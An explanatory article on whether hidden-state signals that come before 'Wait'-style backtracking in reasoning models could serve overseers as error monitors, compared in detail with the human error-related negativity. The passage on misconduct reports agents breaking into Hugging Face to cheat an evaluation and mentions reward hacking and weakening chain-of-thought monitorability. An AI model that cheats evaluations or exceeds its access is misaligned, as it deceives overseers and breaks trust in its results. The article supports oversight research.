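# Internal signals before self-correction in reasoning models as error monitors for oversight

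## The question and the terms it needs

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They often stop, write "Wait" or "But", and revise something they wrote earlier. Researchers call this backtracking. Work since 2025 has found that a model's internal activity changes shortly before the visible revision, and sometimes changes after a mistake the model never revises. Something loosely similar happens in people. An electrical signal appears on the scalp within about a tenth of a second of a slip, often before the person can report it. The practical question is whether the model signals could work as error monitors, which an overseer would read while the model runs to get an alarm early enough to be useful.

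Here is an invented example. Asked how many usable pens a shop has, a reasoning model might write:

> Twelve boxes with 15 pens each make 170 pens. Taking away the 30 broken ones leaves 140. Wait, 12 × 15 is 180, so 150 pens are left.

The error comes at "170" and the written correction begins a sentence later, at "Wait". The first internal sign falls somewhere in between, possibly at "170" itself. The LessWrong post *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1*, a preliminary write-up of one weekend's work, compared a small model's internal activity on sound reasoning and on the same reasoning with one number changed. The activity differed at the changed number, before the model had written any correction. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable result in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Across 146 episodes, certain internal features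 were elevated before the model wrote a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right". The experimenters had pushed the model off topic by altering its internal activity, so the lapses were not natural.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. To write each token, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text. The chain of thought is the tokens the model writes before its answer.

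The model turns text into scores through a stack of layers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model common in this research, has 32. At each token position, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer in turn adds its output to those numbers. The list at a given layer and position is a hidden state. Papers often call the running list the residual stream.

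A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. In the pens example, the hidden states at "170" can reflect the question, the multiplication and the wrong product, but not the "Wait" that comes afterwards. If they differ from the hidden states at a correct "180" in a way that marks the product as wrong, the model has encoded the error before writing about it.

### Reading a hidden state

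A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from hidden states. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher collects hidden states with known labels, such as whether a step contains an error, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. This training does not change the language model.

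A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental features of its training examples. To guard against this, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, followed the usual practice of penalising large weights and scoring each probe on cases left out of its training. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a more elaborate probe, a small neural network that takes in hidden states from every step of the reasoning so far. Only its last stage has the form of the formula above.

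A cruder method needs no fitting. Average the hidden states that have the property, average those that lack it, and subtract:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

The result is a difference-of-means direction, v. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) shortly before backtracking and (1, 1) elsewhere. Then v would be (2, 0). The researcher scores a new hidden state by projecting it onto v, which measures how far the state extends along that direction. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, built such a direction from hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking event. They subtracted the average over all their cases instead of the average over cases without backtracking, which makes v shorter but leaves it pointing the same way.

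The two methods can disagree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates a case where two groups of hidden states overlap heavily along the line between their means, yet a linear classifier still separates them fairly well. A fitted probe takes into account how the hidden states scatter around their means, which the difference of means ignores. So a weak result from a difference-of-means direction does not prove that the hidden states lack the information.

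### Changing a hidden state

A good probe shows that the hidden states contain some information, but a researcher has to intervene to find out whether the model uses it.

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model writes. When Ward and colleagues steered the reasoning model with their direction, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" more often. Steering did not have this effect on the base model, which DeepSeek had trained further to make the reasoning model. Steering needs controls, because random noise also raised the share of "wait" in the same experiments, though by less.

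To ablate a direction, researchers subtract from each hidden state its component along that direction. If the model's performance then drops more than it does when comparable random directions are removed, the model was relying on the ablated direction. A small drop, or none, is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't need the information, since other directions may also carry it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns against using single-direction ablation as a test of this need, because the information survived the deletion in the pretrained models it examined.

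Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. In the pens example, one would run the model on the text with "180" and again with "170", copy the hidden state at one layer at the end of the sentence from the faulty run into the sound one, and see whether "Wait" becomes more likely as the next token. *Finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1* reports a similar experiment on about 21,000 pairs of mathematical reasoning texts. Patching the hidden state at layer 20 reproduced most of the difference between the two runs, as did patching only the part of it along a difference-of-means direction. Patching has an advantage over steering because the copied values come from a real run, whereas steering strongly along a direction can put the model into states it would never reach by itself.

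### Scoring a signal

Suppose a probe scores each of ten reasoning steps on how likely it is to contain an error, and four of the steps do contain one.

| Steps | Probe scores |
|---|---|
| With an error (4) | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Without an error (6) | 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

A monitor needs a threshold. With the threshold at 0.55, the monitor raises an alarm on three of the four faulty steps, a true-positive rate of 75%, and on one of the six sound steps, a false-positive rate of about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four errors but also raises an alarm on three of the six sound steps, a false-positive rate of 50%.

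AUROC summarises how well the scores rank cases across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Four faulty steps and six sound ones make 24 pairs, and the faulty step scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A monitor has to run at one threshold, where it can still raise too many false alarms even if its AUROC is good.

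The same arithmetic applies to the visible word "wait". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) planted one arithmetic error in each copy of a set of correct reasoning passages, then let the model continue both the originals and the copies for two sentences. A version of the open model OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the faulty passages and 25.4% of the correct ones. Before that training, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%. "Wait" therefore does signal errors, but with a high false-positive rate, and both its detection rate and its false-positive rate depend on how the developers trained the model.

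### Four things a signal might track

A probe learns to detect whatever its labels mark. Research on these signals uses four kinds of label, which are easy to confuse.

| What the signal tracks | How a researcher labels a case |
|---|---|
| Coming backtracking | Search the next stretch of text for "Wait" and similar words, or have a person or another model mark the revisions |
| An error just made | Check the step, or plant the error deliberately |
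| A wrong final answer | Compare the answer with the key |
| Coming misconduct | Judge what the model did against what it was allowed to do |

In the pens example the first three coincide, because the slip leads to the "Wait" and the answer would have been wrong without the "Wait". In other cases they often don't coincide.

Models sometimes backtrack when they have made no error. In a trace from *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025), a model looking for three primes that add up to 100 writes "Wait" just to make sure it has not overlooked another combination. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), such double-checking is typical of a "wait" that comes after the model's probability for its answer has already jumped, since the model generally has its solution by then. A probe that predicted every "Wait" perfectly would therefore flag a lot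 of correct reasoning. It would also miss errors that the model never goes back to. In the samples of natural reasoning examined in *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1*, the strongest activation along the paper's error direction fell on a clear mistake that the model did not correct.

An error in the reasoning does not always lead to a wrong final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when errors were planted in reasoning about school mathematics problems, models from the DeepSeek R1 family still gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the error in the text. An alarm in those cases would correctly flag a bad step but wrongly predict the outcome. A wrong answer also need not come from a single bad step. Subhnil and colleagues sampled many continuations from successive points in failed attempts. Some attempts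 went well until a particular step, such as one that introduced a sign error, after which almost no continuation recovered. In others, the chance of success was at most about 10% from the beginning, so no particular step sent the attempt off course. These were the most common kind in both models they tested. An answer key marks all of these failed attempts "wrong", so a probe trained on it is not directly trained to tell them apart.

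Misconduct is even further removed from self-correction. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as separate targets for monitoring. In July 2026, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A model can carry out a plan like that without making a mistake, so a signal that responds to mistakes would not detect it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its probes specifically for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. An error probe might also react to some misconduct, but researchers would have to test it on cases of misconduct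 to show this.

### Why look past the written reasoning

Monitors for AI agents now commonly consist of another language model that reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The chain of thought helps such a monitor only to the extent that it reflects what is driving the agent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls the chain of thought a boon for safety researchers but warns that it doesn't always show what the model is thinking.

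More recent evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without a written chain of thought and how much they can control what they write in one. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together the results led OpenAI to expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

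Overseers can also look for errors in hidden states, which a probe can read whether or not the model writes anything about its mistake. These states are only partly independent of the text because the model computes them from the tokens so far. A probe with a good score may therefore be detecting clues that a careful reader of the chain of thought would also have found.

### The comparison with the brain

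Psychologists have long studied a gap of this sort in people. Someone who presses the wrong button in a fast task produces the error-related negativity (ERN), a negative voltage over the front and middle of the scalp that peaks within about 100 milliseconds of the response, often before the person can report a mistake. Kumaran and colleagues borrow from theories of human confidence to explain how a language model could detect its own errors. If confidence measured only the strength of the choice, the chosen answer would always score highest, so detecting an error requires a second evaluation that can disagree with the first. They found evidence of one in ordinary language models answering factual questions, and they suggest that reasoning models may use it to trigger backtracking, though their experiments involved no chains of thought. The match in timing is weak evidence for the comparison,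 because a model computes "Wait" from its hidden states, so some change in them must come before the word. The comparison has to rest on how early the change comes and whether it tracks the error itself or only the upcoming correction.

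## What the error-related negativity is and when it occurs

Most of what psychologists know about the ERN comes from fast, easy tasks in which people know the rule, mean to follow it, and still sometimes press the wrong key. The task is usually the flanker task, in which participants briefly see a row of letters and respond to the middle one (the target) while ignoring those on either side (the flankers). In *Time Course of Error Detection and Correction in Humans* (2002), Rodríguez-Fornells, Kurzbuch and Münte had 16 people respond to H with one hand and S with the other. The flankers either matched the target (HHHHH) or were the letter assigned to the other hand (SSHSS). Time pressure produced an error rate of 16%.

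### One trial

Suppose H calls for the left hand, S calls for the right, and the row is SSHSS. The flanking S's prompt a right-hand response, and a hurried participant presses the right-hand key by mistake. Throughout the task, electrodes on the scalp record the electroencephalogram (EEG), the changing voltage at each electrode. On a single trial, the error-related negativity (ERN) is mixed with a lot of unrelated activity. Researchers therefore usually align many error trials at the moment of the key press and average them, which cancels most of that activity. Rodríguez-Fornells and colleagues had at least 100 clean error trials per hand from each person.

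The table shows the stages of a typical error. In the electrode names, F stands for frontal, C for central and P for parietal (towards the back of the head), and "z" marks the midline.

| Time from the wrong key press | Event | Main electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| 342 ms before | The letters appear | |
| About 116 ms before | Preparation of the wrong hand becomes detectable | C3 and C4, over the left and right motor areas |
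| 0 | The wrong key goes down | |
| 50 to 100 ms after | The ERN reaches its lowest point | Fz, FCz and Cz |
| 212 ms after | The correct key goes down, if the participant corrects the slip | |
| 200 to 500 ms after | Error positivity (Pe) | Around Pz |
| Next trial | The response is about 18 ms slower | |

The times for the key presses and the hand preparation are averages from Rodríguez-Fornells and colleagues. Pfister, Foerster and colleagues measured the slowing in 30 people doing a similar letter task (*Error-Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto-Cancellation of Action Slips*, 2025). Responses took 460 ms right after an error and 443 ms two trials away from one.

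The size of an ERN means little without a comparison to correct responses. In the experiment by Rodríguez-Fornells and colleagues, the average voltage at Cz over the first 100 ms after the press was −2.4 microvolts on errors and +2.75 microvolts on correct responses. Many researchers therefore subtract the correct-trial average from the error average and report the difference.

The ERN peaks after the wrong response and usually before the corrective one, so a counterpart in a language model should occur between the same two events. In the pens example, the wrong response is the token "170", so the counterpart would appear in the hidden states at "170" or later, but before "Wait". A probe that predicted an error from earlier hidden states might be very useful, but it would not be a counterpart to the ERN, which follows the error.

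### Discovery and source

In the 1960s Patrick Rabbitt showed that people correct their own slips without being told about them. According to *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, external cues made no difference to how quickly his participants corrected themselves in a task with ten possible responses. Around 1990 two groups found an electrical sign of this internal error monitoring. Michael Falkenstein and colleagues named it the error negativity (Ne), and William Gehring and colleagues named it the error-related negativity (ERN). Papers still use both names, often as "Ne/ERN".

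It has been hard to find where in the brain the error-related negativity originates. In 1994 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed that a single modelled source in the midcingulate cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobe, could account for the voltage pattern on the scalp. Many papers call this region the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023), in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*, warn against putting much confidence in that result, because different arrangements of sources can produce the same scalp pattern. Brains also fold differently, and about 70% of people have an extra groove near this region that changes the direction in which the voltage spreads.

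Brain imaging partly narrows down where the ERN comes from. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews an experiment that recorded EEG and functional MRI at the same time. The size of the ERN on individual trials correlated reliably only with activity in a small part of the anterior cingulate. However, *On the relationship between anxiety and error monitoring* (Moser, Moran and colleagues, 2013) lists several other regions that may contribute to the scalp signal, including the lateral prefrontal and motor cortices.

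The most direct evidence comes from electrodes that surgeons implant in the brains of some people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Some of these patients agree to do psychological tasks while the electrodes are in place. In *Single-Neuron Correlates of Error Monitoring and Post-Error Adjustments*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2018) gave such patients the Stroop task, in which they had to name the colour of the ink and ignore the word, as when "red" is printed in green. Some neurons fired differently for errors and correct responses in both the dorsal anterior cingulate and the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), which lies above it and helps to prepare movements. The error response appeared in the pre-SMA first and in the cingulate about 50 ms later. On individual trials, the neurons' responses correlated with the size of an ERN recorded inside the brain.

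In their 2023 review, Fu and colleagues report that the ERN recorded inside the brain peaks about 100 ms after the key press in the pre-SMA and about 130 ms after it in the midcingulate cortex. In one set of recordings, the midcingulate wave occurred only after a wave in the neighbouring supplementary motor area. Some error neurons fire more on errors and others fire less. Those that fire less made up 40% of error neurons in the pre-SMA and 26% in the midcingulate cortex. Macaques have neurons with similar timing. Fu and colleagues conclude that the two regions generate the ERN jointly and that the pre-SMA detects the error first.

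This is good evidence that the ERN reflects real error-related firing, but the patients had epilepsy, doctors chose the electrode sites for medical reasons, and nobody switched off the error neurons to see whether the ERN disappeared. Still, the ERN probably sums activity from at least two brain areas and from neurons with opposite responses, so researchers looking for a counterpart in a language model have no reason to expect it in a single unit or layer.

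### Whether the person notices

To study awareness of errors, experimenters ask participants to report after each response whether it was wrong. People notice most of their errors in the flanker task, so researchers often use harder tasks to get enough unnoticed ones. The ERN can also appear after unnoticed errors, but researchers disagree about whether it is smaller than after noticed ones.

Results are mixed on whether the ERN is larger when people notice their errors. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, cite two studies that found a larger ERN on reported errors and four that found no such difference. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (2020) also lists several studies that found no difference. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers process the recordings. Wang, Gu and colleagues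 (2020), in *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, used a task in which people respond to some stimuli and hold back on others. The ERN did not differ significantly between noticed and unnoticed errors, but oscillations at 4 to 8 cycles per second, which overlap with the ERN, were stronger on noticed errors. Averaging the recordings may therefore obscure a real difference.

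The error positivity (Pe) follows awareness of errors more closely than the ERN does. Many studies have found a larger Pe on errors that participants report, and at least one found it only on those. A common interpretation, which Dumsky and colleagues share, is that the Pe reflects the buildup of evidence that something went wrong, until there is enough for the person to report an error.

Their own experiment tested whether people can notice an error without an ERN. Participants chose among three keys. The target and the flankers always belonged to different keys, so pressing the flankers' key was always wrong, and participants knew this. On a third of the trials, a jumble of letter fragments appeared in place of the target from the start. Participants who pressed the flankers' key on these trials could tell that they had made an error, but not which of the other two keys was right.

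Of the 33 participants, 21 detected more than 40% of these errors, and the main analysis covers only them. They reported 81.6% of the errors they made when the target was hidden, close to the 84.0% they reported for the same kind of error when it was visible. The brain responses came apart:

| Errors on the flankers' key | ERN (microvolts, error minus correct) | Pe (microvolts, error minus correct) |
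|---|---|---|
| Target visible | −1.25 | 2.75 |
| Target hidden | −0.08 (not significant) | 2.43 |

The title of the paper is a little stronger than the data. No response could be correct when the target was hidden, so the researchers compared the hidden-target errors with correct responses from trials that showed the target for 133 ms. When they used correct responses from 250 ms trials instead, the hidden-target errors had a significant negativity of 0.55 microvolts. The researchers attributed this to differences between the two sets of correct trials, which is plausible. But in a direct comparison, the ERN with a hidden target was not significantly smaller than the ERN with a 133 ms target. The experiment shows that people can reliably notice errors when the ERN is very weak, but it is less certain that the ERN was completely absent.

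Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, studied seven patients with damage to the rostral anterior cingulate, which lies further forward than the midcingulate cortex. The patients' rapid error monitoring was impaired, but they could still report their mistakes. Although the group was small, the result suggests that people can report an error even when the early signal is weak. Since ERNs also occur on unnoticed errors, early registration of an error and later awareness of it seem to be at least partly separate.

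### Immediate correction

The ERN's timing suggests that it does not start the correction. When someone prepares to move a hand, the motor cortex on the opposite side of the brain becomes more electrically negative than the motor cortex on the same side. Rodríguez-Fornells and colleagues used this difference to find out when the brain began to prepare the correcting hand.

They made two estimates. First, they compared errors with correct responses and found that preparation of the wrong hand had fallen behind the normal course 68 ms before the wrong key went down. Second, they compared the same people's errors in two sessions, one that forbade corrections and one that required them. Errors in the two sessions began to differ 8 ms before the press. Both times precede the ERN's peak, so the researchers concluded that some earlier signal must set off the correction.

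The 8 ms figure is safer. The errors in the two sessions looked almost identical until about 20 ms before the press, so the weaker preparation at 68 ms apparently occurred even when people were not supposed to correct their errors, and it may reflect hesitation between the two hands. But the later estimate leads to the same conclusion, as does a calculation in *Errors and Action Monitoring* (2020). In one experiment, corrections came 179 ms after the error on average. Muscles start to contract at least 70 ms before a key registers the press, so the correcting muscles were already active by about 110 ms after the error, and the command to move them must have come earlier still. The ERN peaks 50 to 100 ms after the error, which leaves little or no time for it to trigger the correction.

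The ERN is still related to correction. It was larger before fast corrections than before slow ones (−3.5 versus −1.3 microvolts at Cz), and larger when the experimenters required corrections than when they forbade them. The latter difference is hard to interpret because the session that required corrections always came second, and other studies have found that the ERN grows as people learn a task.

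Pfister and colleagues looked at a quicker kind of repair. Their equipment recorded when people let go of the key as well as when they pressed it. People held the wrong key for 120 ms on average and the right key for 142 ms, as though they were cutting the wrong movement short. The researchers then split each person's errors into short and long presses:

| Wrong key presses | Average ERN at FCz | Time of its peak |
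|---|---|---|
| Short | −4.18 microvolts | 52 ms |
| Long | −1.16 microvolts | 75 ms |

A further analysis separated brain activity tied to the start of the press from activity tied to the release, and found an ERN-like wave in each. Pfister and colleagues conclude that part of the ERN reflects cancelling the movement. The data fit that conclusion, but the experiment did not manipulate cancellation, so an error that the brain registers early and strongly might instead produce both a large ERN and a short press. Each average also used only about 19 errors per person.

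None of this has an exact parallel in a language model. The brain can begin to undo a key press while the finger is still moving, but a reasoning model picks each token in one step and cannot take it back, so it can only correct an error in the tokens that follow.

### Slowing on the next trial

If the ERN helped people to be more careful, a larger ERN should lead to a slower and more accurate response on the next trial. In *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues (2023) found conflicting results on slowing and even more conflict on accuracy. People with larger ERNs slow down only slightly more than others. The link between ERN size and slowing is stronger across trials within the same person, both in a meta-analysis and in a study of 874 people.

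Recordings inside the brain suggest where such a link might arise. Fu and colleagues found that they could predict how much a patient would slow down from how closely the firing of error neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate followed the ERN. The same measure in the pre-SMA did not predict slowing, according to Fu's doctoral thesis, *Representations of Action Monitoring and Cognitive Control by Single Neurons*. So the pre-SMA, which responds to the error first, is apparently not the region that adjusts behaviour afterwards.

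Slowing down after an error does not always improve accuracy, and many of the studies that LoTemplio and colleagues reviewed found no gain. Some researchers think people slow down mainly because the mistake distracts them. One theory reconciles the two views by proposing that an error disrupts the next response if that response comes very soon, but that with more time the person can recover and do better. Slowing also seems to be separate from the rapid cancelling of a key press, since the two were practically uncorrelated in the data from Pfister and colleagues.

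### The smaller wave on correct trials

Correct responses often produce a negative wave too, called the correct-response negativity or correct-related negativity (CRN). It has roughly the same timing and scalp position as the ERN but is smaller. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* cites an analysis suggesting that both waves come from the same underlying brain activity. If so, the ERN is the upper end of a graded signal that also occurs after correct responses.

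One explanation for the wave on correct trials is that some of them contain partial errors. Recordings of muscle activity show that people sometimes start to move the wrong hand but stop before pressing the key, and the computer scores the trial as correct. The wave could then still be a dedicated error signal, but some trials would be mislabeled. Another possibility is that the wave reflects competition between the two hands, which can also occur on correct trials. Psychologists still disagree about which computation produces the wave, and some studies find no wave on correct trials.

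The size of the ERN also varies from person to person. In a meta-analysis of 37 studies, Moser and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between anxiety and the ERN's voltage, meaning that more anxious people tended to have larger ERNs. The correlation was −0.35 in studies that measured worry specifically. Differences between people are fairly stable, and *Enhanced Performance Monitoring as a Transdiagnostic Risk Marker* (2025) cites good agreement between measurements up to two years apart. An alarm based on the ERN would therefore need a separate threshold for each person.

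Task difficulty is a more serious problem. LoTemplio and colleagues describe a study, since replicated, in which harder tasks made the ERN smaller and the wave on correct trials larger. This made errors harder to distinguish from correct responses on the tasks where people make more errors and an error monitor would be most useful.

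## Three explanations of the brain signal: conflict, prediction error and self-evaluation

The smaller wave on correct trials is a problem for the oldest explanation of the ERN. On this comparator account, the brain compares a copy of the command it sent to the hand with the response it should have made, and a mismatch produces the ERN. *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) describes an experiment that supports the account. People responded with two fingers of each hand, and the ERN was largest when they used both the wrong hand and the wrong finger.

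People can make an error and recognise it within a tenth of a second. The usual explanation is that they respond before they have finished processing what they saw. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) quotes Rabbitt and Vyas, who compared choosing a response to a committee that acts on the early votes and then finds that the later ones go the other way. Rabbitt and Vyas also found that people corrected more of their errors when the stimulus stayed visible for longer, which is expected if corrections depend on late information.

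A comparator has nothing to detect, though, when the response matches the intention, so *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* treats the wave on correct trials as the main objection to the account. Defenders of the account can reply that some correct trials contain a partial error, such as a twitch of the wrong hand. The timing is harder to explain, because the brain must already favour the correct response to find a mismatch, but in simulations by Yeung and colleagues the ERN began while the wrong response was still more active. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that a comparator could avoid this problem by working continuously, without waiting until one response is clearly stronger. Such a comparator would differ little from their own account.

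### Conflict between responses

Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, proposed that the anterior cingulate measures how strongly incompatible responses compete, and that strong competition prompts other regions to increase attention to the task. Monitoring this conflict does not require knowing which response is right.

To put a number on conflict, Botvinick and colleagues wanted a measure that grows with the activation of the competing responses and with their number, and that is highest when they are equally active. They chose the energy measure that John Hopfield had introduced for neural networks in 1982:

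E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of response i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between responses i and j. Competing responses inhibit each other, so the weight is negative and the minus sign makes the conflict positive. With only two responses, conflict is proportional to the product of their activations, so it is zero if either response is inactive.

As an illustration, suppose that just after an error the wrong response has an activation of 0.7 and the right one has reached 0.6. With an inhibition of 3, the value Yeung and colleagues used, the conflict is 3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.26. After a correct response, the activations might be 0.9 and 0.05, which gives 3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. The conflict after the error is about nine times as large. (The activations are invented. The double sum in the formula counts the pair twice, which doubles both results and leaves their ratio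 unchanged.)

Yeung and colleagues' model shows how such activations could arise. It performs a flanker task with three letters, in which the middle letter is the target and the outer two are flankers. Units for the letters excite two response units, one for each hand, while attention units strengthen the influence of the middle letter. Every unit is noisy, and the model responds when either response unit crosses a threshold. Most errors happen because noise and the flankers push the wrong unit over the threshold before the middle letter has had its full effect. The model continues to process the letters, so the right unit becomes more active while the wrong one is still active from the response just made. This adds conflict on error trials, which emerges around the time of the response and peaks 80 ms later, much like the ERN. The researchers did not tune the model to produce this result.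 They took its settings from earlier work on behaviour and brain imaging.

After a correct response, further processing strengthens the response already made, so conflict on correct trials should come mostly before the key press. Yeung and colleagues identified this conflict with the N2, a negative wave that follows the stimulus and appears at a similar place on the scalp to the ERN. They tested 16 students on incongruent trials, where the flankers call for the other response, and congruent trials, where they call for the same response. The difference in the N2 between the two kinds of trial peaked 88 ms before the key press, and the ERN peaked 56 ms after it. The model produced the same 144 ms gap, although the researchers had not fitted it to these data. It did worse on the relative sizes of the two waves and made both last too long.

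### Why congruent errors should produce more conflict

The conflict account predicts a larger ERN after errors on congruent displays such as HHHHH than after errors on incongruent ones such as SSHSS, and researchers have found this pattern. Some took the finding as evidence against the account, because incongruent displays create more competition before the response and so seem likely to produce the larger ERN after errors.

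If someone sees HHHHH and presses the key for S, every letter supports the correct response, H, which quickly gains activation and competes strongly with the response just made. After the same mistake on SSHSS, the flankers still support the wrong response, which inhibits the right one. The activations of the wrong and right responses might be 0.7 and 0.6 after the congruent error (HHHHH), and 0.8 and 0.3 after the incongruent error (SSHSS). Conflict would then be 3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.26 after the congruent error and 3 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.72 after the incongruent one. It is lower after the incongruent error because the right response's activation is proportionately much lower, while the wrong response's is only slightly higher.

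Several studies have found a larger ERN on congruent errors. People rarely make such errors, which can distort the comparison, because studies that measure the distance between a wave's peaks get larger values when they average fewer trials. Dumsky, Maier and Steinhauser (2023), in *Effects of the number of competing responses on neural signatures*, note that this bias could explain the best-known result, from Scheffers and Coles (2000). It could not explain the results of two later studies that measured average voltage.

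Dumsky and colleagues tested the account differently. Their 27 participants pressed one of four keys to report the colour of a middle square. The two squares beside it had either the same wrong colour or two different wrong colours. As the researchers had predicted, the N2 was larger on correct trials and the ERN was smaller on errors when the wrong colours differed. The smaller ERN does not follow from the formula alone, because an extra active response adds products to the sum, which would increase conflict after an error. The ERN should shrink only if the two wrong responses hold back the right one enough to outweigh that increase.

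### Detecting an error from conflict

The ERN is the result of error detection in the comparator account, but in the conflict account it is information that another process could use to detect errors. Yeung and colleagues tested whether that information was enough to detect errors by adding up the conflict after each simulated response and signalling an error whenever the total passed a threshold.

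In a version of the model set to favour accuracy over speed, one threshold caught 75% of errors with a false-positive rate of 4.5%. Because the model made only 90 errors in 1,000 trials, the detector produced about 68 correct alarms and 41 false ones, so only 62% of its alarms were correct.

Some conflict remains briefly after a correct response, and the detector improved greatly when it ignored that period. With a delay of about 100 ms, the accuracy version caught 95% of errors, and fewer than 3% of its alarms were false. In Rabbitt's experiments, people given enough time reported 80% to 95% of their errors, and 7% to 9% of their reports were false alarms. The similarity shows that conflict could support human error detection, but not that people use it.

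### Evidence against the conflict account

Results from bilingual speech seem to be evidence mainly against one version of the conflict account. In *Monitoring of language selection errors in switching* (Zheng, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), 24 Dutch speakers named pictures in Dutch or English, depending on the colour of a frame. They made more errors when switching into Dutch, their stronger language, probably because they had been suppressing it to speak English. Yet the ERN was larger after errors in switching into English, where there was less conflict.

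Zheng and colleagues tested a model of speech by Nozari and colleagues, in which the ERN reflects conflict before the response and should grow with the error rate. The result contradicts this model but may be compatible with the theory of Botvinick, Yeung and their colleagues, which concerns conflict after the response. If the suppressed Dutch word becomes active slowly after the speaker has said the English one, there will be little conflict and a small ERN.

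The wave on correct trials is harder for the 2004 model to explain. Imhof and Rüsseler (2019), in *Performance Monitoring and Correct Response Significance in Conscientious Individuals*, report that this wave is larger after incongruent displays than after congruent ones, which suggests that it is related to conflict. But almost no conflict remains in the model after a correct response, and Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot produce the wave. They suggest the wave might instead reflect an evaluation of the response's timing, or brain activity left over from the appearance of the letters.

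The brain may register both conflict and errors. LoTemplio and colleagues describe an experiment that used muscle recordings to identify partial errors. Theta-band brain rhythms were stronger on partial and full errors than on correct trials. Full errors also had a distinctive pattern in the slower delta band, which conflict alone would not explain.

### Outcomes worse than expected

Negative feedback can produce a wave like the ERN even when no responses are competing. In an experiment by Miltner and colleagues, people pressed a button when they thought one second had passed, and then learned whether they had been close enough. Negative feedback produced a wave over the front and middle of the scalp, called the feedback-related negativity. Yeung and colleagues concede that conflict monitoring does not explain this wave.

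Holroyd and Coles proposed that both waves reflect a reward prediction error, the difference between the outcome now expected and the outcome expected a moment earlier. They took the idea from temporal-difference learning, a method for training computer programs by reward. In its standard form, the error is:

δ = r + γV(new) − V(old)

V(old) and V(new) are the future rewards expected before and after an event, r is any reward received at that moment, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A negative δ means that things turned out worse than expected.

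Suppose a correct response earns 1 point, an error earns nothing, and γ is 1. A practised participant expects 0.8 points on average. When the participant responds with the wrong finger, the expectation falls to 0.1. The participant has not received any points yet, so δ = 0 + 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. When the feedback then confirms the error, δ is only 0 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.

A beginner who is still guessing which key is right expects 0.5 points both before and after the press. The press therefore carries no bad news, and the whole drop comes with the feedback:

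| Participant | δ at the wrong key press | δ at the negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0 | −0.5 |
| Practised | −0.7 | −0.1 |

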